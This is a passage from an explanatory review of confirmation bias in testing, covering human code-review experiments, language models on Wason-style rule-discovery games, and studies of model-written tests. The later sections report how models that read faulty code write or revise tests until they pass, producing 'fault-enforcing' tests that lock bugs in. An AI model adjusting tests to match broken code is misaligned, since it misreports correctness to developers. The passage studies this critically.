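The differences in the first column were not statistically significant, so the experiment provides no evidence that seeing the author's tests, or seeing them first, affected how well reviewers found bugs in the code. It did change how they divided their attention. Reviewers who began with the tests found more than twice as many of the bugs in the tests, but fewer maintainability problems in the production code, such as misleading names. However, the experiment was not designed to mislead reviewers, and tests that deliberately avoided the faulty cases might have had a stronger effect.

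Reviewers disagree about whether to read the tests or the production code first. In a survey of 103 developers for the same study, 18% always or almost always started with the tests, and 40% never or almost never did. Supporters of starting with the tests said that they give a short description of what the code should do. One respondent preferred to read the production code first and decide what needed testing before looking at the author's tests. This gives the reviewer a list of cases that the tests haven't influenced, but a reviewer who builds the list from the code alone may still miss whatever the code's author missed.

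Evidence on guided reading is mixed. Porter and Votta gave inspectors of requirements documents specific scenarios to work through, with more detailed instructions than an ordinary checklist. According to the summary by Spadini and colleagues, the scenarios helped significantly and two later groups of experiments agreed, but two other studies contradicted them without explaining why. Finding gaps in a requirements document is a different task from finding a wrong result in a program, so even the favourable results may not carry over to code review.

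Automation may also draw reviewers' attention away from tests. Sun and colleagues (2026) repeated part of *When testing meets code review* (Spadini, Aniche and colleagues, 2018) using projects on GitHub. GitHub reviewers talked more about superficial improvements to test code, and less about finding defects, than reviewers on Gerrit, another code review platform. Discussion of defects declined further after projects adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests automatically. Reviewers may have trusted the automated results, but other changes in the projects over time could also explain the decline.

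### Developers working with language models

Developers who use language models spend more of their time judging code they didn't write. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professionals work on their own projects for an hour each while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, 808 of which involved a language model, and labelled the biases they saw in each.

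They found "belief confirmation" in 77 of the 808 actions (9.5%) and in eight of the 14 developers. The category covers any choice or interpretation based on prior beliefs, so it is much broader than a preference for confirmatory tests. One developer accepted ChatGPT's suggestion of a charting library because he already had that library in mind. Another had received a faulty answer earlier and dismissed a later, correct one because he thought it was the same answer. His prior belief led him to reject good work, whereas confirmation bias in testing is usually associated with accepting faulty work.

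Developers later undid or discarded 26 of the 77 actions (34%), compared with 29% of all actions involving a model. The researchers found no significant link between belief confirmation and reversal. However, reversals are a poor measure of this bias. Someone who accepts faulty code because it looks as expected has no reason to undo it until the fault shows up, which may take more than an hour.

Zhou and colleagues found two other habits that were each more common than belief confirmation. In 156 actions, developers favoured a quick result over a sound one, and in 102 they preferred the model's suggestion without evidence that it was better. One professional pasted in code without reading it, found that it failed, and did the same with a second model until something ran without errors. A developer who works this way is hardly choosing between kinds of test.

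### Why people test what should work

Incentives explain part of the pattern. Authors who want their code accepted have little reason to try to break it, and in test-driven development each test defines something the program should do next, which leads to positive tests. But the reviewers in *Primers or Reminders?* had no stake in the code and were told to find as many defects as possible. Without a comment to help them, 15 of 17 still missed the null parameter.

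Testers also favour specified behaviour because it takes less work to test. The specification usually supplies the expected result, whereas someone who tests unspecified behaviour must first decide what the right result would be. Time is also limited, and several developers told Spadini and colleagues that this is why they give production code priority over tests. In both review experiments, people who spent longer found more bugs of at least one type. They chose their own pace, so this may only mean that careful people take longer, and it does not show how a deadline would affect the results.

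Incomplete specifications have more direct support as an explanation, because the 1994 research experimentally varied how complete the specifications were. Fuller specifications reduced the bias, perhaps simply by giving testers more behaviour to test, including the handling of bad input, but they did not remove it. They would not help much with a fault like the one in the second-largest-value program, where the specification already says "distinct" but a tester still has to think of repeating the largest number.

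The comment about null parameters is the best evidence that people often fail to think of an alternative. It mentioned one way the code could fail, and the share of reviewers who found another bug of that type rose from 12% to 62%. The reviewers evidently had the skill to find it and were willing to look.

But the comment may also have changed their idea of what counted as a bug. Some reviewers who missed the null parameter said they generally assume they will not receive a wrong object as input. On that assumption, null is an illegal input and failing on it is not a bug. The other group learned from the comment that a fellow reviewer disagreed. Some of them may have revised their view of which inputs were legal, instead of remembering a case they had forgotten. Repeating the experiment with a specification that explicitly allowed null would separate the two explanations.

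## Do language models try to disprove their own hypotheses?

Researchers have given language models versions of Wason's 2-4-6 task to test whether the models look for evidence against their own guesses. In experiments published in 2026, most models mainly proposed cases that fitted their current guess. A few of the strongest models used most turns to propose cases that did not fit, and simple instructions made several others propose such cases more often.

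### Wason's game with other rules

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on games modeled on Wason's. Three of the models played both with and without a *thinking mode*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The paper counts the two versions of each as separate models, for a total of eleven.

Each game starts with three whole numbers that fit a hidden rule. In each of 45 rounds, the model states its best guess at the rule and gets no feedback on it. It then proposes a new triple and is told "yes" or "no". The model succeeds if any of its guesses is right. Every starting triple fits four rules. For example, 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "all positive", "contains a prime" and "never increasing". The researchers used 20 starting triples and made a separate game for each rule a triple fits, which gave 80 games.

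The researchers checked whether each proposed triple was compatible with the rule the model had just announced. Like Wason, they divided the number of incompatible triples by the number of compatible ones and took a low ratio as a sign of confirmation bias. Without special instructions, the ratios ranged from 0.14, or one incompatible triple for every seven compatible ones, to 0.72. In Wason's experiment, the ratio averaged 1.79 for students whose first announced rule was right and 0.24 for those whose first was wrong.

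Thinking mode made models more successful but did not make them test more sceptically. The three models that played with thinking mode both on and off were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

| Model | Games solved, no thinking | Games solved, thinking | Ratio, no thinking | Ratio, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
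| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking must have helped in some other way, perhaps by producing better rules or making better use of the answers. Some of the higher ratios without thinking may be accidental. One model proposed the rule that all the numbers were prime and then tried 2, 4, 35. That counts as an incompatible test whether it was deliberate or the model mistook 4 and 35 for primes. Qwen3-14B without thinking had the highest ratio, but it solved only 18 games, 14 of them with a first guess made before any test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly lower ratio, 0.66, and solved 58.

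The ratio has a more basic problem. As Klayman and Ha pointed out, a compatible test can refute a guess that is too broad. Suppose the hidden rule is "all prime" and the model, starting from 97, 67, 37, guesses "all positive". If it then tries 4, 6, 8, the "no" it gets refutes its guess, but the test still counts as a sign of bias in the ratio. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that their hidden rules are generally broad, but several are not, including "all cube numbers" and "all end with 1".

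Most of the tests in the ratio also come from games the model lost, because a lost game runs for all 45 rounds, while the count in a solved game stops at the first correct guess. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, about 85% of the tests come from lost games. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how a model behaves when it is stuck.

### Two instructions that helped people

Across models and instructions, a higher ratio correlated with more solved games. Jhaveri and colleagues borrowed two instructions from experiments on people to see whether changing how the models tested would also change the results.

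In the *dual-goal* version of Wason's task, which Tweney and colleagues introduced in 1980, the experimenter labels triples DAX if they fit the rule and MED if they don't, and participants have to work out both rules instead of one. This is logically the same task, since MED only means "not DAX", but Ball and Gale (2006) report in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task* that it raises the success rate from about 20% to over 60%. They found that people also did better when the labels were "fits" and "does not fit", so the unfamiliar names were not essential.

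One explanation is that people still run positive tests, but now on both rules. Someone who thinks that DAX triples rise in equal steps may suppose that MED triples rise in unequal steps, and try 1, 2, 7 to confirm the guess about MED. The experimenter answers "DAX", which refutes both ideas.

Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, found little support for this. They told 43 students that 2-4-6 was DAX and gave them an example of MED. Of the 23 students whose MED example was 6-4-2, 17 found the rule, compared with 4 of the 20 whose example was 4-4-4. Everyone had ten tests, so the amount of testing cannot explain the difference. Students who found the rule tried only slightly more triples with unequal steps than the others, but far more descending ones (3.8 on average, against 1.4). Showing 6-4-2 next to 2-4-6 nearly reveals the rule,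 so the experiment mainly shows how much a well-chosen contrasting case can help.

The *think-in-opposites* instruction tells people how to find such a case for themselves. They pick one property of the example, make up a case with the opposite property, and check whether it still fits the rule. Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023), in *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, used shapes to teach 60 people the method, to avoid mentioning any property of numbers. In the 2-4-6 task, 78% of the trained participants found the rule within three attempts, compared with 37% of 60 untrained ones. On the first attempt, 27 trained participants found it, compared with 3 untrained ones.

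The method works by elimination:

- The numbers 2, 4, 6 are even, so try 3, 5, 7. The answer is "yes", so evenness doesn't matter.
- They rise in equal steps, so try 2, 4, 10. The answer is "yes", so equal steps don't matter.
- They ascend, so try 6, 4, 2. The answer is "no", so the order probably does matter.

This helps explain why participants who test descending triples are more likely to find the rule. A "no" to 6, 4, 2 does not refute "increasing by two", but it shows that ascending order is the property to keep once other tests have ruled out the rest. The method is less reliable for rules about only some of the numbers. If the hidden rule were "contains an even number", 3, 5, 7 would get a "no", and the participant might wrongly conclude that all three numbers have to be even.

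The training had also made people look closely at the example, which might have been enough to improve their results. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) therefore added a group that listed the properties of 2-4-6 and built triples from them without using opposites. Only 38% of that group found the rule. The other two groups have the same success rates as in 2023, so the new group's result is the main addition. People who used opposites tried fewer triples before each attempt at the rule than untrained people, but a greater variety.

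Branchini and colleagues suggest that the method is easy to follow because people can keep testing in their usual way. People shift their attention from even numbers to odd ones, then produce an example of odd numbers. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* likewise concludes that people are willing to run negative tests when these clearly serve their goal.

### What the instructions did for models

Jhaveri and colleagues put these instructions into the models' prompts. In the dual-goal games, the model had to state a DAX rule and a MED rule in every round. In the opposites games, the prompt described the method and added advice to test both triples that confirm the model's idea and triples that contradict it. Because of that added advice, the results don't isolate the effect of thinking in opposites, whereas the 2025 experiment on people did.

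Qwen3-32B in thinking mode improved from solving 41% of the games to 61% with opposites and 60% with the dual goal. Its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests rose from 0.14 to 0.54 with opposites and 0.77 with the dual goal. Qwen3-14B in thinking mode gained even more from the dual goal, improving from 34% to 58%, but most other models gained less and some solved fewer games. The paper's summary gives an average improvement from 42% to 56%, but the results for each model show that this average covers only the six that used thinking mode.

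| Average share of games solved | Six models with thinking | Five models without | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 42% | 19% | 32% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 25% | 41% |
| Dual goal | 57% | 13% | 37% |

Across all eleven models, the two instructions together raised the average success rate from 32% to about 39%. Among models run without thinking, more than half of the gain from opposites came from one model, Llama 3.3. The dual goal caused a statistically significant drop in these models' average success rate. Qwen3-32B fell from 33% to 10%, and its first guess was right in all eight games it still solved.

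Jhaveri and colleagues do not explain the drop, but the length of the answers may help explain it. Models without thinking wrote between 6 and 24 tokens per turn (a token is a word or part of a word), little more than the required line. Models with thinking usually wrote a thousand or more. An instruction that describes a procedure may not help a model much if the model has no room to carry out the procedure. The dual goal also gives the model a second rule to track.

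Even with thinking, the effect of the dual goal varied widely between types of rule. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score only from 73% to 78%, but the score rose from 6 games out of 15 to 14 on rules about positive and negative numbers, and fell from 13 out of 15 to 8 on rules about odd and even numbers. These samples are small, but they suggest that an instruction that helps on average may not help with a particular problem.

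A further experiment gave the three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules, told them that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests per game. Even without special instructions, their ratios were between 0.55 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 to 0.19 in the open game. Models seem to run more challenging tests when they can see the alternatives. Doherty and colleagues similarly found that people choose better evidence when the task lays out what each hypothesis predicts. Part of the difficulty may therefore be thinking of alternatives.

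The same experiment shows that running more incompatible tests does not always help. With the opposites instruction, Qwen3-14B's ratio rose from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model solved 79% of the games either way. Jhaveri and colleagues think these games were too simple for the testing strategy to matter much.

### Training models to test opposites

An instruction in the prompt changes a model's behaviour only while it is there, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour in. They had a "teacher" model play 1,600 games with the opposites instruction and recorded its reasoning and the triple it proposed in each round. They then trained a "student" model to produce the same reasoning and triples from the ordinary prompt. The games used different rules from those in the final test.

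After training on its own opposites games, Qwen3-32B solved 64% of the test games, up from 41%. This is slightly better than it did with the instruction in its prompt, although its ratio rose only to 0.33. Qwen3-8B went from 21% to 35% after training on its own games, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. It reached 59% after training on the larger model's opposites games, but it also reached 44% by imitating the larger model's ordinary games, so more than half of the improvement to 59% came from learning from a stronger model.

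The training carried over in part to the Blicket task, which psychologists devised for children. Some objects in a set are "blickets", and a hidden rule about them determines when a machine turns on, such as "at least one blicket is on the machine" or "all of them are". The player places objects on the machine, watches whether it turns on, and must name the blickets and the rule. Qwen3-32B improved from 57% to 77% after training on the number game alone. The untrained model reached 86% when given a version of the opposites instruction written for this task. Qwen3-8B, trained on its own games, improved only from 32% to 34%.

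Jhaveri and colleagues also tested the trained models on hard mathematics problems. A model that gave a wrong answer was told so and could try again up to five times. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students, the trained Qwen3-8B solved 60% of the problems, compared with 33% for the untrained version. On a harder set called Beyond AIME, it solved 40%, up from 30%. The larger model's gains, from 73% to 80% and from 52% to 54%, were not significant.

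The mathematics result is useful evidence that the training can make a small model less likely to repeat a failed approach. It is less relevant to finding errors, because the model did not have to discover that its answer was wrong. In a review, whether the work is wrong is the main thing the reviewer has to find out.

### A game about categories

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces the numbers in the 2-4-6 task with words, partly because the original task is probably in models' training data. The player sees three things that belong to a hidden category and has 20 turns to identify it. On each turn, the player either tests three new things, stating its current hypothesis and its reasons, or guesses the category and is told whether it is right. A separate copy of the same model acts as judge.

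The researchers chose the starting examples from a narrow part of the category, so that the player's first hypothesis would usually be too narrow. In one game, the examples were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line (a sense organ in fish) and a third eye. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat incorrectly guessed that the category was sensory organs. It later tried a heart, a kidney and a lung, which the judge accepted, and then gave the right answer, body parts.

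Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, with 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model that does not reason before answering, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. The small GPT-5-Nano won only 12%, even though it does reason.

Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive, meaning that it expected the items to fit its current hypothesis. For models without reasoning, the share was between 66% and 82%. Across the twelve models, those with a higher share of positive tests tended to win fewer games (rank correlation -0.78).

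This seems to differ from the number games, where every model favoured compatible tests, but most of the models are different and so is the measure. Jhaveri and colleagues checked whether a triple fitted the announced rule. Bertolazzi and colleagues had the judge, another copy of the player's model, infer from the player's stated reasons whether it was trying to confirm or refute its hypothesis. Their share of positive tests therefore depends on how well the player explains itself and how well the judge interprets the explanation.

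Bertolazzi and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games. It implies that a typical language model would win about 88% of games if all its tests were negative and about 10% if all were positive. Mistakes by the judge made little difference. The analysis accounted for differences between language models, but not for differences in difficulty between games. Games whose category was "artifact" (any man-made object) were by far the hardest and also had the largest share of positive tests. A hard game might make a model both more likely to lose and more likely to run positive tests, so the gap between 88% and 10% probably overstates how much changing testing habits alone would help.

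Negative tests may not be enough to lead a model to the right hypothesis. In one lost game, GPT-5.2-Chat found plenty of evidence against its hypotheses but could not come up with the right one. It started from three electrical parts, and the hidden category was artifacts. Nine of its 14 tests were negative. By the fourteenth turn, its tests had shown that mechanical parts, a desk, a sofa and a lamp fitted, and that a rock, a tree and a river did not. "Man-made objects" would have explained all of this, but the model then guessed "non-living things" and "countable nouns", tested ideas about syllables and spelling, and ran out of turns.

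### Do models know when a negative test is needed?

A model that mostly runs negative tests may have recognised that its hypothesis is too narrow, or it may always test that way. To distinguish these possibilities, Bertolazzi and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini classify how the model's hypothesis compared with the hidden category at every test in every game.

For almost all the models, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the tests, as the researchers had intended. Only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. The share of tests that refuted the model's current hypothesis ranged from 18% for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B. Models that ran more positive tests refuted their hypotheses less often, with a rank correlation of -0.94.

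These results show that negative testing works in this game, but not whether any model switches to positive tests when its hypothesis is likely to be too broad. The published results report test types and hypothesis types separately. A model that ran negative tests three-quarters of the time, whatever its hypothesis, would do well here because its hypotheses are usually too narrow. In a set of games where they were usually too broad, three-quarters of its tests would be useless.

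The comparison of won and lost games is also inconclusive. GPT-5.2-Chat ran positive tests 20% of the time in games it won and 50% of the time in games it lost. But in lost games, its hypotheses more often overlapped with the hidden category without being contained in it, as "carnivore" overlaps with "animal" because some plants eat insects. A positive test can refute such a hypothesis, so some of the extra positive tests may have been reasonable.

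In the artifact game, the model missed one clear opportunity to disprove its own hypothesis. After the judge had rejected happiness, freedom and velocity, the model guessed "tangible physical objects". A positive test with rocks or trees would have shown that this was too broad, but the model guessed without running one. On the next turn it tried an apple, a mountain and a table, but to test an idea about syllables. It did not try a set of only natural objects until five turns after the guess. One game can't establish a general weakness, but a better experiment would collect such cases, with equal numbers of hypotheses that are too narrow and too broad.

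### What carries over to code review

Neither experiment involved reviewing code, and Jhaveri and colleagues list debugging among the uses they have yet to test. Neither included models released since mid-2026, which may behave differently. There are also reasons to expect different results in code review even from the same models.

The clearest one is that the two tasks call for opposite kinds of test. The category game and many of the number games are designed to reward negative tests, whereas a reviewer finds counterexamples with positive tests. A model that has learned to look for cases outside its hypothesis might try illegal inputs, and so appear more sceptical while finding fewer real faults.

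A reviewer can also stop at one valid counterexample, without having to replace the refuted hypothesis with the right one, which GPT-5.2-Chat could not do in the artifact game. The share of tests that refute the current hypothesis is therefore more relevant to a review than the share of games won. That share was 59% for GPT-OSS-20B and 50% for GPT-5.2-Chat.

Finally, the models in these games tested their own ideas, whereas a reviewer tests someone else's claim. A model might find that easier to attack, or it might defer to the author. Neither experiment provides evidence on this.

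The opposites method is easier to transfer than the advice to run negative tests, because it starts from the examples rather than the tester's expectations. In the second-largest-value program, the author's examples were [1, 2, 3] and [10, 4, 7]. Both contain three numbers, all positive and all different. A reviewer can reverse one of these properties at a time by trying a longer list, a list with negative numbers, and a list with repeats, which is the only change of the three that can expose the fault.

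Even then, the result depends on which opposite the reviewer chooses. The strict opposite of "all different" is "all the same", but [5, 5, 5] is not a legal input, because the specification requires at least two different values. If the reviewer uses "one value appears twice" instead, both [5, 3, 3] and [5, 5, 3] fit, but only the second exposes the fault. A model following the method would need to check its new input against the specification and try more than one way of breaking the pattern before deciding that the pattern doesn't matter.

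## What happens when a model writes tests after reading the code?

A well-chosen input exposes a fault only if the test's expected result is correct. Developers usually show a language model the program when they ask it for tests, so the model can take the expected results from what the code does. If the code is wrong, the test may be wrong in the same way. Many tools make this worse by keeping only tests that pass on the current code.

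### How a fault becomes an assertion

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) gives an example from SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. One SciPy function takes an optional optimizer. The researchers planted a fault that inverted the check for a missing optimizer, so that an ordinary call without one raised an error. A model read the faulty code and wrote a test asserting that such a call raises an error. The test passes on the faulty function and fails once the fault is fixed.

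Test-writing tools commonly work in a loop:

1. The model reads the code and writes a test with an input and an expected result.
2. The tool runs the test on the same code.
3. If the test fails, the tool sends the model the error message, and the model revises the test.
4. After a set number of attempts, the tool discards any test that still fails.

Suppose the model had first written a test that correctly expected the SciPy call to work. The test would have failed with an unexpected error, and the easiest way to make it pass would have been to expect that error. In the second-largest-value program, the same kind of revision would change a correct expected value of 3 to 5. If the model had left the test unchanged, the tool would have discarded it. Either way, the project would lack the one test that could have revealed the fault. The loop always treats a failure as a fault in the test, whereas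 a developer would ask whether the code or the test is wrong.

Charoosaei and colleagues sort tests by how they turn out on the faulty program and on the correct one.

| | Passes on the correct program | Fails on the correct program |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the faulty program** | Weak | Fault-enforcing |
| **Fails on the faulty program** | Fault-revealing | Invalid |

When the code is faulty, a rule that keeps only the tests that the code passes will discard every test that reveals the fault, however good the model is.

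Researchers often judge these tools by code coverage and by the share of tests that pass. The SciPy test does well on both, since it runs the faulty line and passes. A correct test of the same call would also run that line but fail, lowering the tool's score.

### The first experiments

In 2024, two groups measured how much faulty code misleads a model. In one study, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis asked four models whether assertions in Java tests were correct. The models saw either the original code or a copy with a small planted fault. With the whole class in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60% of the correct assertions when the code was right and 47% when it was faulty. DeepSeek V3's acceptance rate fell from 55% to 39%. The intended behaviour was the same in both conditions, so the models must have judged the assertions partly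 by the code.

Warning GPT-4o-mini that the code might be buggy made little difference. A later revision of the paper adds GPT-5-mini, which reasons before it answers. GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of correct assertions when shown correct code and 65% when shown faulty code. It was more accurate overall than GPT-4o-mini, but its acceptance rate dropped more with faulty code.

The models did use other evidence of what the developer wanted. A test name such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath" reveals the expected behaviour. When the researchers replaced the names of tests and variables with generic ones such as "test0" and "var0", GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 13 to 15 percentage points.

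This experiment shows that faulty code leads models to reject correct answers. It provides weaker evidence of how often they accept the wrong answers that the faulty code produces, because the researchers did not match the incorrect assertions to the planted faults.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had eleven models write tests from five prompts. The tasks came from three collections of programming problems, and the table averages the results over the three collections. A test counts as correct if it passes on the correct program. The last column gives the share of a set of faulty programs that the correct tests caught.

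| What the prompt contained | Correct tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72% | 41% |
| Description and correct code | 74% | 47% |
| Description and incorrect code | 47% | 38% |
| Correct code only | 62% | 36% |
| Incorrect code only | 47% | 23% |

Correct code helps because a model that copies the code's behaviour gets the right answers. But a reviewer does not know whether the program is correct, so they must choose between giving the model only the description and adding code that may be wrong. Adding incorrect code cut the share of correct tests from 72% to 47%. The share of faulty programs caught fell much less, from 41% to 38%, presumably because one correct test is enough to catch a fault and the models wrote several per task.

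Huang and colleagues also examined the errors in the incorrect tests that GPT-4 wrote for one of the collections. When the prompt included a description, nearly all of these tests had a wrong expected result. When the prompt contained only incorrect code, almost half had a wrong input instead. Only about 5% had a wrong input when the prompt contained only correct code, so the missing description alone does not explain the wrong inputs.

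The best-known result from this study concerns 41 tasks with real bugs from Python projects, for which the models saw only code. The models detected 13.5% of the bugs after reading the corrected code and 7.1% after reading the buggy code. The result is less solid than these figures suggest. A detection counts only if every test the model wrote for the task was correct. If any correct test counts, the figures are 35% and 31%. Two of the eleven models account for about four-fifths of the gap between 13.5% and 7.1%, and five models show no gap. The researchers also kept only the 41 of 993 tasks for which at least one of the two prompts produced correct tests.

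### Does it matter whether the code comes first?

A developer may ask a model for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this affects the tests' ability to detect bugs. Their tool repaired only tests that would not compile and kept tests that failed on the code. Any loss of detection therefore came from the model reading the code, not from discarding failing tests.

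The researchers began by collecting programs with real mistakes made by models. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini) each wrote ten solutions to every Python problem in HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The researchers ran the solutions on the tests that come with the problems and kept those that gave a wrong result without crashing. They dropped any that failed more than half of the tests, because almost any test would catch those. If a problem still had several faulty solutions, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests, which left faults that were harder to find than most.

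The models then wrote tests in a new session from the description, the code or both. A fault counted as detected if at least one test revealed it. Adding the code to the description lowered detection for every model, by between 9 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18 for GPT-4.1-mini. Detection with both was only 1.9 points higher than with the code alone, and the difference was not significant for any model.

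That conflicts with Huang and colleagues' results, in which adding a description to incorrect code raised detection from 23% to 38%. The choice of faults may explain the conflict, since Huang and colleagues picked a wrong solution to each task at random, whereas the 2026 study used the one that failed the fewest tests. A description may help a model notice an obvious contradiction in the code but not a subtle one.

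To imitate an everyday conversation, the researchers inserted the faulty program as if the model had just written it, then asked the model for tests. These tests detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written in a new session from the description alone.

The two conditions that Konstantinou and colleagues compared differed in whether the model had seen the code, although they present them as testing after coding and testing before it. A developer who already has the program could presumably get the same benefit by asking for tests in a new session that doesn't include the code.

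Prompts that made the models reason did not close the gap. The researchers tried three, all with the code in view. One had the model summarise the code first, another had it reason step by step about what to test, and the third had it draft tests and then answer questions meant to expose mistakes in them. Average fault detection was 13 to 16 points lower with these prompts than with the description alone. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also reasoned before answering in every condition, and the code still misled them. Perhaps careful reasoning about a faulty program mainly produces a more accurate account of what it does, including the fault.

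Test count and line coverage did not explain the gap either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with the self-checking prompt and 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Both sets ran more than 97% of the lines. The tests written from descriptions were often the least likely to *trigger* a fault, that is, to use an input on which the faulty and correct programs give different results. The models that read the code therefore triggered faults at least as often, but then tended to assert the wrong result.

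The researchers weakened the descriptions of the MBPP tasks in three different ways. Tests written from the weakened descriptions alone still detected 11 to 14 points more faults than tests written from the full description and the code.

The better method still missed three-quarters of the faults. The study also used only faulty programs, so it does not show how often correct programs would fail tests written from a description. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, about 28% of such tests were wrong, so someone who uses them will have to work out which failures are real.

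### Faults in real projects

Those experiments used short, self-contained programs. Charoosaei and colleagues studied 145 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project has accepted) from SciPy, the quantum computing framework Qiskit and the data-analysis library pandas.

The researchers planted faults by making small edits to the functions that each pull request changed, such as swapping one arithmetic operator for another. A program with such an edit is called a *mutant*. They made 60,780 mutants and dropped those that the project's own tests caught, assuming that developers would not have merged them. They also dropped mutants that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not distinguish from the original with a test, even when it could see both versions and had eight attempts. Of the 60,780 mutants, 16,416 (27%) led to a test that the researchers could classify.

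The same model wrote those tests. It saw the code before the pull request, the faulty code after it, and the diff between them. It had up to six turns to produce a test that covered the new lines and passed. An ordinary tool would have discarded tests that still failed after the last turn, but the researchers kept them to count the ones that revealed faults.

| Type of test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
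|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test. An ordinary tool would have removed the fault-revealing and invalid tests, so fault-enforcing tests would make up a larger share of what developers receive than they do in the table. That share is 11% in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas.

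Like the SciPy example, 37% to 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing tests. A model could mistake a crash for deliberate input checking. But even excluding tests that expected errors, fault-enforcing tests were 2.6 to 4.3 times as common as fault-revealing ones.

Part of this is due to the loop, in which the model spent up to six turns trying to make its test pass. Some of the fault-enforcing tests may therefore have started out as fault-revealing ones. Charoosaei and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend studying tools that do not require tests to pass. But the loop cannot be the whole explanation, because the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues did not require tests to pass and detection still fell from 25% to 14%.

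Planted faults also differ from real ones. The researchers found that many of the fault-revealing tests caught obvious, unrealistic edits, so a model might reveal real faults even less often. They used only one model, a small one. A stronger model might notice more faults, but it might also be better at making the test pass, which is the loop's goal.

Tools discard failing tests for a good reason. Across the three projects, 5,389 tests still failed on the faulty code after the last turn, but only 626 (12%) were fault-revealing. The other 88% also failed on the correct code. A developer would have to investigate about nine failing tests to find one that pointed to the fault, even though every program in the experiment was faulty. The search would take longer if most of the code were correct. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest that tools report failing tests as possible faults, but this is sensible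 only if something else narrows down the failures first.

### How long do the wrong tests last?

The same study followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through as many as 49 later pull requests. After each one, the researchers put the fault back into the new version of the code and ran the test again. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests, depending on the project, still enforced their fault. The researchers dropped almost all the others because developers had rewritten the faulty code. Only seven, all in pandas, began to reveal their fault, because later changes happened to make the faulty code crash.

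This is less surprising than it sounds, because a test that asserts the wrong result keeps asserting it until somebody edits it, and the researchers restored the fault every time. The more useful finding is that the projects' own tests would seldom have exposed the fault. A test written by developers failed on the fault after some later pull request in 36% of cases in SciPy, but in only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

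When someone finds and fixes such a fault, the generated test fails on the corrected code. The developer then has to decide, possibly months after the model wrote the test, whether the fix broke something or the test was always wrong. A developer who trusts the test may undo the fix.

Charoosaei and colleagues also simulated projects that merge one faulty change after another, with up to 24 faults in the code at once. A test that enforced one fault almost always still enforced it when the other faults were present. The researchers call the simulation a deliberately adverse stress test, and it doesn't estimate how many such faults a real project contains.

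### Models do not always copy the code

Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, found many cases in which models wrote tests whose expected results differed from what the code did. They asked eight models to write tests for short Java and Python programs from a public collection. They kept only the programs for which all of the model's tests passed, changed one line so that the program behaved differently, and asked for tests of the new version in a new session.

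The models wrote 119,163 tests for these altered programs, and 23,977 of them failed. Of the failing tests, 99% ran the changed line and passed on the original program, which the model had not seen in that session. One original program read a number n and then n strings, and printed the number of different strings. The researchers changed it to read only n − 1 strings. GPT-5.2 wrote a test with ten different strings and an expected output of 10, but the altered program printed 9.

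Haroon and colleagues count this as a failure, because they had asked for tests of the code as it stood. They think the models were reproducing patterns from programs in their training data. But if the altered line was a mistake, the test that expects 10 is the one a reviewer needs. By that standard, about 20% of the tests revealed a fault, compared with 2% to 5% in the study of SciPy, Qiskit and pandas.

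The loop probably explains some of that difference. Haroon and colleagues let the models repair tests that did not compile, but did not make them revise tests until they passed. An ordinary tool would have reported that the test expected 10 and got 9, and the model could have changed the number. The programs were also short, public and possibly familiar. The researchers had kept only those the model could already test without a mistake. A model has much less information to work from when it tests a function deep inside a large library.

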